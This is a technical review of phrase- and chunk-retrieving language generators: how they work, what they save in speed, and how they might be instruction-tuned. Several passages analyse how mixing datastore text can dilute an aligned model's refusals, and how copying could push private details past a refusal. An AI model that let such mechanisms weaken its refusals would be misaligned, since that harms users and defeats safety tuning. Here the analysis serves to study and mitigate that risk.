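Li, Livescu and Zhou (2025) observe in *Chunk-Distilled Language Modeling* that models complete some phrases almost automatically. After "The Hitchhiker's Guide to the", for example, a model is nearly certain to write "Galaxy". They run a model over a text and store each highly predictable sequence of tokens as a chunk, along with the token just before it and a vector for the earlier context. For the aligned models, every token in a chunk had to have a probability of at least 0.9.

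When the model is writing, the system considers only chunks that followed the same token as the one just written. It finds the chunk whose stored context is most similar to the current one and converts the similarity s into a probability of acceptance:

q = (s − η) / (1 − η), or 0 if s is below η

Here η is a tuned threshold. If η is 0.75 and the similarity is 0.9, q is 0.6. In the researchers' generation tests, the system added a whole chunk to the reply whenever its q was above 0.5. Otherwise the model generated one token as usual. The model never checks the chunk, although the researchers note that such a check would be easy to add.

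In one experiment, researchers built a datastore for each of three instruction-tuned models from that model's own replies. Each model answered the first question of all 80 MT-Bench conversations five times, and the researchers extracted chunks from these replies. They then asked the same questions again.

| Model | Passes through the network saved | Time per token saved | Passes saved by REST |
|---|---|---|---|
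| GPT-2 XL, conversational version | 43% | 20% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 25% | 12% | 6% |

These savings depend on repetition, since the datastore already held five answers to every question. Li, Livescu and Zhou have in mind services such as customer support, where similar questions recur. The comparison also puts REST at a disadvantage, because it had to search the same collection of short chunks. With its own large collection of conversations, REST had cut Vicuna's time per token by about 40% on this benchmark.

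An earlier version of the paper stated that using a datastore of the model's own phrases does not change its output distribution. The published version repeats this claim in its introduction, but its description of the method says the distribution may shift slightly. This is right, because a copied chunk can differ from what the model would have written this time. But the shift should do less harm than one caused by copying from an encyclopedia, since every chunk comes from a reply the aligned model wrote itself.

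The two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, consistently preferred the replies with chunks. This is surprising because the method only reuses the model's own wording. Chunks may steer the model towards its most predictable phrases and away from poor choices it would otherwise make by chance. This explanation fits the earlier version's results for Llama 2 and Mistral, in which the replies with chunks had lower perplexity under the original model than its ordinary replies did.

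In an example from the earlier version, the researchers told Mistral to speak as much like Elon Musk as possible and explain why people need to go to Mars. With the strictest of three thresholds, the reply opened with "Hey there! Elon Musk here." The two replies with looser thresholds gave similar arguments but did not introduce the speaker as Musk. Three replies are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest what could go wrong, since a stock phrase about Mars can easily fit the topic without fitting the voice the user asked for.

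### Phrases chosen by people

Developers can also fill the datastore with phrases the model doesn't already favour. Li, Livescu and Zhou filled one with the text of every link in Wikipedia's article on Alan Turing, then had the three aligned models answer 5,000 questions about him. The number of different linked names and terms in Llama 2's answers rose from 130 to 153. English experts compared the fluency of 200 Llama 2 answers with and without copying. They rated 120 pairs about equal, preferred the version with copying in 46 and preferred the plain version in 34. For Mistral, they rated 147 pairs about equal, preferred the plain version in 30 and preferred the version with copying in 23.

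Mentioning more names doesn't make an answer more accurate, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, found that accuracy improved too.

A second test used invented people with phone numbers, office addresses and other private details. The researchers asked 1,000 questions about them and counted how often the reply contained the right detail. Llama 2's replies contained it 1.3% of the time without any information about these people, 75.5% with all of it in the prompt, and 77.5% with the datastore.

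Success in this test means disclosing private information, which an aligned model may have learned not to do. A refusal and a wrong phone number get the same score, so the score doesn't show whether copying overrode any refusals. Copying could override a refusal because once the model writes "Her phone number is", the system can insert the number even if the model was about to decline. But the model has to begin the sentence, so a refusal from the first word might still prevent this.

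### A trained network instead of a datastore

In place of a kNN datastore, *MLP Memory* mixes in the predictions of a network trained to imitate one. The network has about a billion parameters, and its training loss combines two parts:

loss = 0.4 · KL(p_kNN ‖ p_memory) − 0.6 · log p_memory(correct next token)

The first part makes the network imitate the search, and the second trains it on the words that actually came next. The trained network takes up about 4 GB, whereas a kNN datastore for the same 5 billion tokens takes up 40 TB, according to the paper. The network starts replying 5.6 times as fast as kNN-LM. On five question-answering tests, it raised the average score of Llama 2 7B from 32.8 to 35.4 and that of Mistral 7B from 32.1 to 36.1.

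All the language models named in these experiments are base models, so the results don't show whether the network would work well with an aligned one. The tests cover question answering, classification and the detection of made-up statements. The paper presents the detection results as a reduction in hallucinations, but the task was to spot errors in existing text, and a model can get better at that without making fewer errors itself.

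The best weight for the memory network varied by task, and too much weight hurt performance. On the test of detecting errors in summaries, Mistral scored 50.3% alone, 52.4% with a memory weight of 0.35, and 46.7% with a weight of 0.9.

The paper also gives a few examples of what a kNN search contributes to predicting individual words. For the surname "Bradley" in a passage about the Korean War, the base model gave a probability of 0.01 and the search 0.74. For "in", after "first in Gibraltar and later", the base model gave 0.65 and the search 0.01. The memory network did well on both, with 0.75 and 0.44. The table labels the search figures "kNN-LM", but they must be its predictions before mixing, because with the weight of 0.1 that the paper gives kNN-LM elsewhere, the mixture would be at least 0.58 for "in". These examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that stored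 text can be very good for predicting names and poor for predicting grammatical words like "in".

### Why mixing can dilute aligned behaviour

An aligned model differs from its base model at only a small share of tokens, many of them near the start of a reply, where the model begins to answer or refuse. Mixing in text from encyclopedia articles and web pages makes the output more like ordinary documents again, and it can do so at those same tokens.

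Suppose, hypothetically, that an aligned model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 97% of the time, and that nothing in the datastore begins that way. Giving the datastore a weight of 0.25 lowers the chance of a refusal to 0.75 × 0.97, or 73%. A weight of 0.65, the best value for kNN-LM when its datastore covered an unfamiliar kind of text, lowers it to 34%. The replies that replace refusals need not be harmful, since many might just be encyclopedia prose on the same subject.

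Always choosing the most likely token would hide the loss at the lower weight, because a refusal would still be the most likely opening. At the higher weight, a document-like opening could become more likely than the refusal.

Several things can limit this dilution. The aligned model's predictions take the copied text into account, so they may bring the reply back to aligned behaviour within a few words. NEST reduces the datastore's weight when no match is clearly better than the others. If the stored text consists of good replies, mixing may strengthen aligned behaviour, for the same reason that examples of good replies in the prompt help a base model. The risk of dilution therefore depends on what the datastore contains and how much weight it gets, and the studies of these methods provide little evidence of how large the risk is.

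Strict checking avoids the problem altogether. In REST, every token in the reply is one that the aligned model picked, and the draft only determines how many picks fit into one pass. Speculative decoding with a small draft model reaches the same result by a different rule, which accepts a draft token with probability

min( 1, p_large(token) / p_small(token) )

and otherwise draws a replacement. If the small model proposes "crewed" half of the time and the large model gives it a probability of 0.1, the system accepts one in five of these proposals. "Crewed" then appears 10% of the time, just as if the large model had written alone. A refusal that had a 97% chance before still has a 97% chance, whatever the datastore contains.

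The same guarantee prevents the datastore from adding knowledge. If an aligned model names a former president of Peru as the current one and the datastore has the right name, a strict check will reject the correction because the model wouldn't have written it. Li, Livescu and Zhou give this as a reason for leaving the check out. No method can both preserve an aligned model's output exactly and correct the facts in it.

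Developers can get around this by supplying the facts through the prompt and using copying only for speed. *RASD* describes prompt lookup decoding, which takes its drafts from the prompt. If the prompt includes retrieved passages, the model can quote them quickly and still check every word. The reply is exactly what the aligned model would have written from the same prompt without copying, so any passages that weaken the model's refusals will still do so.

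### Gaps in what the studies measured

The table compares the main results reported for each method.

| Method | Aligned models tested | Can stored text change the reply? | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Vicuna 7B and 13B | No | Speed |
| NEST | Llama-2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B | Yes | Facts, text continuation, speed, traceable text |
| Chunks from the model's own replies | GPT-2 XL (conversational), Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes, probably slightly | Speed, similarity to ordinary replies, preferences of AI judges |
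| Chunks chosen by people | The same three | Yes | Names and terms used, private details, fluency |
| MLP Memory | None named | Yes | Facts, classification, error detection, speed |

None of the main results cover refusals of harmful requests or a test of exact instruction-following such as IFEval. The closest evidence is that AI judges preferred replies with chunks on MT-Bench, whose questions resemble everyday requests. But that experiment used the safest datastore, one built from the model's own answers to the same questions. In the two experiments with human-chosen phrases, people judged only fluency.

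The gap matters most for NEST, because it can copy the largest share of a reply from text that wasn't written for the user. Li, Chen and colleagues chose aligned models and left examples out of the prompts to imitate realistic use, but they scored replies on factual accuracy and similarity to reference texts. A paragraph of accurate encyclopedia prose would get a high FActScore even if the user had asked for two simple sentences about a singer's life.

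## How could a generator that retrieves phrases be trained to follow instructions?

No one seems to have published a phrase-retrieving generator tuned on users' instructions or on people's choices between replies. Researchers have built several more of these generators since Cao and colleagues named alignment as future work, but have mostly trained them to continue Wikipedia articles. A few related experiments address parts of the problem. The other obstacles are inferred from how each training method works, and no experiment has yet tested them on this kind of model.

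### Phrases as extra vocabulary entries

CoG and the phrase-table model write a phrase in one step but split it into tokens before reading it back. In *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) made phrases behave like ordinary tokens as both input and output. A phrase encoder turns each phrase's tokens into one vector, and the system adds these vectors to the model's input and output tables. The usual next-token formula then applies to the vocabulary and the phrases together. The vector depends only on the phrase's words, so "went to the moon" has one entry however many documents contain it.

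Liu and colleagues trained the model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no instructions. They used random groups of two to five words as phrases, with at least five tokens between phrases. They found it crucial to interleave phrases and tokens, since the model could otherwise lean towards writing only one or the other. The model also struggled to tell a phrase from shorter and longer versions of itself, such as "went to" and "went to the moon", so they added these versions to the wrong answers used in training.

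With GPT-2 as the starting model, this raised MAUVE from 20.47% to 25.69% and cut the time to write a passage from 1.10 to 0.99 seconds. In 100 human comparisons, the phrase model won 57 and lost 21. Its perplexity was worse, at 8.03 against 3.60, perhaps because the test passages began with only ordinary tokens. With TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, MAUVE rose by about two points.

In one of their tests, TinyLlama came close to following an instruction, though nobody had tuned it to cite. Its instructions came from a prompt containing a question, three documents, and a worked example of an answer with citations. Every phrase taken from a document carried that document's number, so copying the phrase also cited the source. Citation precision rose from 1.5% to 29.3% and recall from 0.6% to 9.8%. With the phrases switched off, both fell below 1%, so the phrases account for the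 gain. The answers improved about as much without phrases, which suggests that the extra training on Wikipedia improved them.

In *DVAGen*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) packaged this approach as a toolkit and tried it on base versions of newer models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, again training on WikiText-103. For most models, they trained one version with the language model and phrase encoder together and another with the language model frozen. The table gives both results where available. The "Variety" score falls when a text repeats word sequences.

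| Base model | MAUVE, tokens only | MAUVE, with phrases | Variety, tokens only | Variety, with phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 21.7 | 24.3, 24.4 | 81.5 | 66.1, 76.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.7 | 24.9, 23.6 | 84.2 | 67.8, 73.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.7 | 24.6 | 71.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.6 | 25.3, 26.4 | 74.4 | 72.0, 77.1 |

Adding phrases improved the Qwen models' MAUVE scores but made their text more repetitive, and it made little difference for Llama. The clearest benefit was that each step produced more text (4.8 to 4.9 bytes instead of 3.2 for the smallest model). The gains over a plain language model were much smaller than those Cao and colleagues reported with GPT-2, although the two sets of tests aren't comparable. The finding that a frozen language model did about as well as a trained one is more useful for alignment, because developers could in principle attach phrases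 to a chat model without changing its tuned weights.

### Rewards, requests and chat models

Xue, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Flow of Spans*, trained a phrase-retrieving generator with a reward. Their model, FoSS, starts from GPT-2 and continues passages of about 32 tokens. The reward for a finished text combines two scores:

reward = p_LM(text)^α · p_human(text)^(1 − α)

The first part of the reward is the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the text. The second comes from a preference model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss used in RLHF to score human continuations above the generator's own. α sets the balance between them. FoSS is trained with generative flow networks, a method that aims to make the probability of each text proportional to its reward rather than to maximise the reward. For example, if α is 0.5, the language model assigns two continuations equal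 probability, and the preference model scores them 0.8 and 0.2, the generator should write the first twice as often as the second.

FoSS scored 31.65% on MAUVE, compared with 26.14% for CoG and 23.43% for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Without the preference model, FoSS scored 28.25%. So a phrase-retrieving generator can learn from a reward that includes a preference model. But the preferred text was always the human-written one, and there was no request to answer, so a fluent encyclopedia paragraph would earn a high reward regardless of what a user wanted.

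Training on pairs of requests and suitable outputs has worked outside ordinary language, in protein design. In *Protein Design with Dynamic Protein Vocabulary*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) trained a generator called ProDVa on about 392,000 pairs of written descriptions and proteins. ProDVa builds proteins from amino-acid tokens and fragments of natural proteins. On 507 test cases, a structure-prediction program predicted a fold with confidence for 77% of ProDVa's designs, compared with 47% for Pinal, a leading system trained on 1.76 billion pairs. Both systems recovered about 30% of the requested functions.

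ProDVa finds the 16 known descriptions most similar to the request and takes its fragments from the proteins they describe. A text generator could likewise take phrases from good replies to similar instructions. Proteins are easier in one respect, because a reference database already marks where their meaningful fragments begin and end.

The only direct measurement of instruction-following comes from a system without a datastore. *zip2zip* (2025) turns sequences that recur in the current text into new multi-token units, and a small network computes their vectors as they appear. Geng, Gentilini and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *zip2zip++* and applied it to four instruction-tuned models. For comparison, they gave the same models identical extra training without the new units. The table shows results for two of the models.

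| Test | Phi-3.5 (3.8B), tokens only | Phi-3.5 with units | Phi-3 (14B), tokens only | Phi-3 with units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 38% | 32% | 49% | 40% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75% | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58% | 32% | 57% | 31% |

The models still followed instructions, but less well, and the larger model did worse than with the original zip2zip, which scored 43%. The new units contained only text already in the conversation, so some of the decline seems to come from changing the units in which a tuned model reads and writes, even without copying from an encyclopedia.

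Accuracy also depended heavily on which units the system formed. Phi-3.5 solved 36% of the GSM8K problems under the original method, and adding only a rule against merging digits raised this to 61%. The system also never merges the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. A phrase-retrieving generator would need the same protection, because a copied phrase that spanned one of these tokens could end the reply or start a new turn.

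### Cutting replies into phrases

Instruction tuning needs a target for every step of a reply. In its answer about the moon landing, InstructGPT wrote "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". A phrase table built from Wikipedia probably contains "went to the moon", but probably not "they took pictures of what they saw". Refusals and clarifying questions would be even harder to build from Wikipedia's phrases, because encyclopedias seldom contain either or address the reader directly.

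Missing phrases wouldn't stop the training. In Cao and colleagues' method, a position where none of the 128 best candidates matches the real text keeps its earlier target, which can be a single token. Over stretches of single tokens, the procedure becomes ordinary instruction tuning. But if nearly all the replies in the training data are built from single tokens, the model could learn that phrases don't belong after an instruction and stop copying them. This is a realistic worry because Liu and colleagues had trouble balancing tokens and phrases.

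Developers could add a collection of good replies to the datastore, much as REST drew its drafts from ChatGPT conversations. This would supply plain explanations and conversational wording. Stock openings might still be missing from the phrase table, because Cao and colleagues filter out the most frequent phrases, but the generator can easily produce short common phrases without retrieving them. A bigger drawback is that a phrase traced to another chatbot's answer is much weaker evidence than one traced to an article, and people value copied text partly because they can trace it.

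Choosing which copy of a phrase the model should retrieve is also difficult. Cao and colleagues chose the copy whose surrounding text most resembled the training text, but the text before a reply is a user's request, which resembles few passages in an encyclopedia. Matching on wording alone might point the model to an unrelated article, such as one about a film.

Training also differs from use, because a developer who already has the reply can search for phrases that fit it, whereas a deployed system has to find them before the reply exists. Xue and colleagues had a similar problem with FoSS. When it could choose only among phrases from the current batch of training documents, the sentences it sampled were poor and training became unstable. They added phrases from 128 documents on related topics, so that training included the kind of material the model would later retrieve. Instruction data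 would presumably also need phrases retrieved using only the instruction, many of them useless.

### Preference tuning over many paths

DPO compares how much tuning has changed the probabilities of two replies. In a phrase-retrieving generator, each of those probabilities is a sum over generation paths. Suppose the preferred reply about the moon landing has just two paths, one that copies "went to the moon" and one that types every token. With invented numbers, here are two possible outcomes of training:

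| Preferred reply | Copying path | Typing path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| After tuning, outcome A | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| After tuning, outcome B | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

Suppose also that the rejected reply falls from 0.020 to 0.010 in both cases. With β at 0.1, the loss is

− log σ( 0.1 · log(0.040 / 0.020) − 0.1 · log(0.010 / 0.020) ) = − log σ(0.139) = 0.626

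for A and for B alike, down from 0.693 before tuning. Outcome A is a model that nearly always copies the phrase, with a source attached, and outcome B is one that hardly ever does. DPO can't tell them apart, because people compared the texts and the texts are identical.

In practice, DPO would tend to preserve the model's existing copying behavior unless another part of the loss addressed it. This is because the gradient of the logarithm of a sum weights each path by its share of the total. If copying initially makes up 90% of the reply's probability, it gets 90% of the weight.

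FoSS avoids this ambiguity with a fixed rule. Its training works backwards from a finished text and treats every available last piece as equally likely. If the table contains every phrase in "The Moon rises", the last piece could be "rises", "Moon rises" or the whole sentence, each with probability one third. If it is "rises", the piece before it is "Moon" or "The Moon", each with probability one half. A perfectly trained model would therefore give one sixth of the sentence's probability to the path that generates it word by word, and the rest to paths that include a phrase. The rule is arbitrary, and developers who wanted more copying could choose a different one.

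Keeping only the top candidates causes a more serious failure. The phrase-table model assigns probability only to its 128 best candidates at each step. Suppose the preferred reply is a refusal that begins with "I", no phrase in the table matches its opening, and "I" ranks 129th. Every path to the refusal then has zero probability, so their sum is also zero. DPO uses the logarithm of this sum, which is minus infinity. Training can't correct this, because a candidate left out of the calculation receives no gradient. If the rejected reply has zero probability instead, the loss falls to zero and the pair stops affecting training, even if the preferred reply is still very unlikely.

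The obvious fix is to calculate probabilities at every step over the whole vocabulary, as Liu and colleagues do, along with the phrases retrieved for that instruction. Generating a token from the vocabulary then always has some probability. The starting model and the tuned model should also use the same list of phrases. Otherwise, part of the measured change would come from differences in the retrieved phrases.

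Whether the paths can be summed efficiently also depends on how the model takes in its own output. The phrase-table model takes copied phrases back in as tokens, so its state after "The Moon" is the same whichever path produced those words, and dynamic programming can add up the paths with little computation. In the designs of Liu and colleagues and *DVAGen*, a phrase goes back in as a single unit, so the state depends on the path. Those designs generate text faster, but an exact sum would require following every path separately.

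*zip2zip++* has the same difficulty and partly avoids it. Its units contain at most four tokens, so each can be written in at most eight ways. The method adds up their probabilities in a single extra pass, which takes 1.6 times as much computation as the usual calculation. For Phi-3.5 on Wikipedia text, this lowered perplexity from 14.9 to 13.6, so the usual split had been missing a noticeable amount of probability. The calculation still uses the standard split for all earlier text. With phrases of up to ten words and a long reply, the approximation could be much rougher.

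Developers could also skip the sum over paths. If the generator writes both replies itself, the system can record the path it took for each, and DPO can compare those two paths. This is simple, but training can make the recorded path less likely without making the reply itself less likely. Suppose the rejected reply has a copying path and a typing path, each with a probability of 0.010. Training on the recorded copying path might cut its probability to 0.001 while the typing path rises to 0.020. The loss would fall substantially, even though the total probability of the rejected reply had risen from 0.020 to 0.021.

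### Reinforcement learning with a changing set of phrases

Reinforcement learning suits this kind of generator better in one way, because the system can record the path of every reply and the reward doesn't have to depend on it. In FoSS, both reward scores are computed from the finished text, split into ordinary tokens.

The main problem is the number of choices. With 137 million phrases available as well as the vocabulary, a model that tries choices at random will almost never find a useful phrase, so the reward has little to reinforce. Xue and colleagues limited the choices by collecting phrases of two to eight tokens from a limited set of documents. For the first pass through the data, they trained the model on paths cut from human text. After that, 80% of the training paths were new ones from the model, and the rest came from a store of earlier paths. An epoch took 10.5 hours on eight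 processors, compared with 9.25 hours for a similar method that used only tokens, so the increase in training time was modest at this size.

The drift penalty in RLHF can be based on the probability of the text or of the copying path that produced it, a choice that doesn't arise with a token-by-token model. In outcome A, the preferred reply became twice as probable as a text, but its copying path became 3.8 times as probable. With β at 0.1, the text-based penalty is 0.07 and the path-based penalty is 0.13. The path-based penalty would discourage the model from changing how it writes a reply, even when the words stay the same. That might be useful if the developers want to preserve how the model copies phrases, but a hindrance if they want to change it.

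Developers could instead add a bonus for copied text to the reward. But this could train the generator to insert loosely related phrases, so the bonus would need a check that the source supports the sentence.

The set of phrases also changes whenever somebody edits the datastore. FoSS still generated text well after such a change. Trained on Wikipedia and then given a legal collection without further training, it scored 32.17% on legal text, compared with 26.85% for a GPT-2 trained on that text. Refusals are harder to preserve. If developers train a generator to decline requests for dangerous instructions and someone later adds chemistry manuals to the collection, the model gains phrases that no reward discouraged. It might still avoid them, since phrases with similar vectors get similar scores. But a safety test run before the change would be weak evidence about the system after it.

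### When tuning moves a model away from its datastore

A kNN datastore holds hidden states that a particular model produced. Tuning changes the model's weights, and so the hidden states it produces, but not the ones already stored. The tuned model then searches the old model's hidden states using its own as queries, a problem known as index drift.

For example, a datastore of two-number vectors might have an entry at (1, 0), followed by "Oliver", and another at (0, 1), followed by "a". Before tuning, the model turns the text "Dickens is the author of" into the vector (0.9, 0.2). Its squared distance is 0.05 from the first entry and 1.45 from the second, so the search returns "Oliver". Tuning moves the vector for the same text to (0.4, 0.7). The squared distances become 0.85 and 0.25, so the search returns "a". The tuned model may represent the meaning of the text as well as before, but its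 vectors no longer match the entries.

Developers can rebuild the datastore by running the tuned model over the whole collection again. This is tolerable after a single round of instruction tuning, but reinforcement learning changes the weights at every update, so the datastore would be out of date almost all the time. Developers could instead keep a frozen copy of the original model just for searching, but they would then have to run two models, and the copy would still represent an instruction the way a base model does.

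The phrase-table model largely avoids the problem because its phrase vectors are frozen, so the loss trains the prefix encoder to match fixed targets. RA-DIT kept its stored vectors usable in the same way. During instruction tuning, however, the loss can keep the prefix encoder aligned with the phrases only if the training data contains phrase targets. If most replies consist of single tokens, the encoder learns mainly from those and could drift away from the table. Mixing in ordinary documents with phrase targets would be a natural safeguard.

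In NEST, the chat model that writes the reply also builds a new datastore for each request, so there are no old vectors to become outdated when the model changes. Liu and colleagues also encode phrases as needed, from a few dozen retrieved documents. For a developer who expects to tune a model repeatedly, building a small collection on demand looks more practical than maintaining a huge one. However, the system then depends on the initial document search, a dependence that Cao and colleagues set out to remove.

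### Can an instruction steer a search?

A phrase-retrieving generator uses the prefix encoder's output to search for the next phrase. To follow "explain this to a 6 year old", the encoder has to turn that request into a vector that lies near simple phrases and far from technical ones. Research on document search offers some indirect evidence on whether encoders can do this.

Embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for searching, follow instructions badly without suitable training. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (*Your Prompt Should Do More*, 2026) tested eight of them with about 50 instructions and found that irrelevant instructions often worked as well as relevant ones. With one of the better models, a string of random letters was among the most successful instructions on a set of science questions.

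They then added a paraphrase of each question to the collection. A model told to find the answer should pass over the paraphrase. On the science questions, the share of right answers that the best model ranked first fell from 21.4% to 6.2%. The other seven models scored below 4%, even with the instruction that worked best for each. On another dataset, a Qwen3 embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters fell from 72.4% to 1.4%. When asked for an answer, the models returned another question, much as GPT-3 responded to the moon-landing request with more requests like it.

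Training fixed much of this. Myntti and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen3 model with the paraphrases as wrong answers, and it then ranked the right passage first 47.0% of the time when paraphrases were present. Without them, its score fell only slightly, from 72.4% to 70.6%. Fine-tuning on the same data without the paraphrases didn't help. *INSPIRE* (2026), a test of searching for speech recordings, also found that instructions helped only retrievers trained with them, and only on one of its four datasets.

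An earlier system, Promptriever, by Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024), was trained on nearly 500,000 examples with instructions. Some of the wrong answers in its training data were passages that matched the query but not the instruction. A phrase-retrieving generator could be trained similarly, using phrases on the right topic but in the wrong style as wrong answers. For the moon-landing request, "the lunar module's descent stage" could be a wrong answer and "landed on the moon" a right one. The wrong phrases that Cao and colleagues used in training help the model learn which words come next in a document, but don't specifically target this kind of error.

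A single network can learn both to search and to reply. Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024) trained GritLM on both tasks, using instructions to distinguish them, and it matched models trained on only one. Good search vectors and good replies therefore don't require incompatible weights. But GritLM searches and writes in separate modes. It produces one vector for a whole query, whereas a phrase-retrieving generator has to search again at every step, using a vector that also serves to predict the next token.

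### Typed style and copied content

Alignment mostly changes style words, and retrieval is most useful for names and facts. This suggests that an aligned model could generate the greeting, transitions and refusals as single tokens, and copy the substance as phrases from the datastore. This would ease several of the obstacles, because the datastore wouldn't need conversational text and instruction tuning would mostly concern token generation, for which ordinary methods work.

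Some results fit the idea. Nudging already divides the work between two models in a similar way, and the phrase-table model's text was less factual without its phrases. In the citation test by Liu and colleagues, phrases supplied the sources, but the answers were nearly as good without them.

Following the frozen models in *DVAGen*, developers might freeze a chat model and train only a phrase encoder. At the start of a reply, before the model has written any phrases, the relative odds of its tokens would be exactly the chat model's, and phrases could only take a share of the total probability. That could dilute refusals, as a kNN datastore with a fixed weight can. However, this share depends on the model's state and the phrase vectors, so training could push it close to zero where a refusal should begin and let it rise before a name or a date. The training would need examples of refusals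 in which phrases that fit the request were available but not used.

Style and content can't be fully separated, though. If the model is explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old, the audience affects which facts and nouns it should use, as well as the words between them. An accurate phrase copied from an encyclopedia has its own vocabulary and level of detail, and a longer phrase determines more of the reply. The words the model types can also reverse the meaning of the ones it copies. For example, whether copying "the landing was staged" does harm depends on whether the model has just typed "Some people wrongly believe that".

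Long copied spans would also skip the points where alignment most affects the output. In reasoning models, tuned and untuned versions differ most at the beginnings of sentences. After copying a phrase of two to ten words within a sentence, the model resumes generating before the next sentence starts, but a span of 64 tokens, the most NEST can propose, may cover several sentences. Even short units may weaken instruction following, since IFEval scores dropped in *zip2zip++* with units of at most four tokens.

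The conjecture is therefore most plausible for short, self-contained text whose wording hardly depends on who is asking, such as names, dates, titles and quotations. For explanations and advice, a generator that followed instructions well would probably write most of its reply word by word instead of retrieving phrases.
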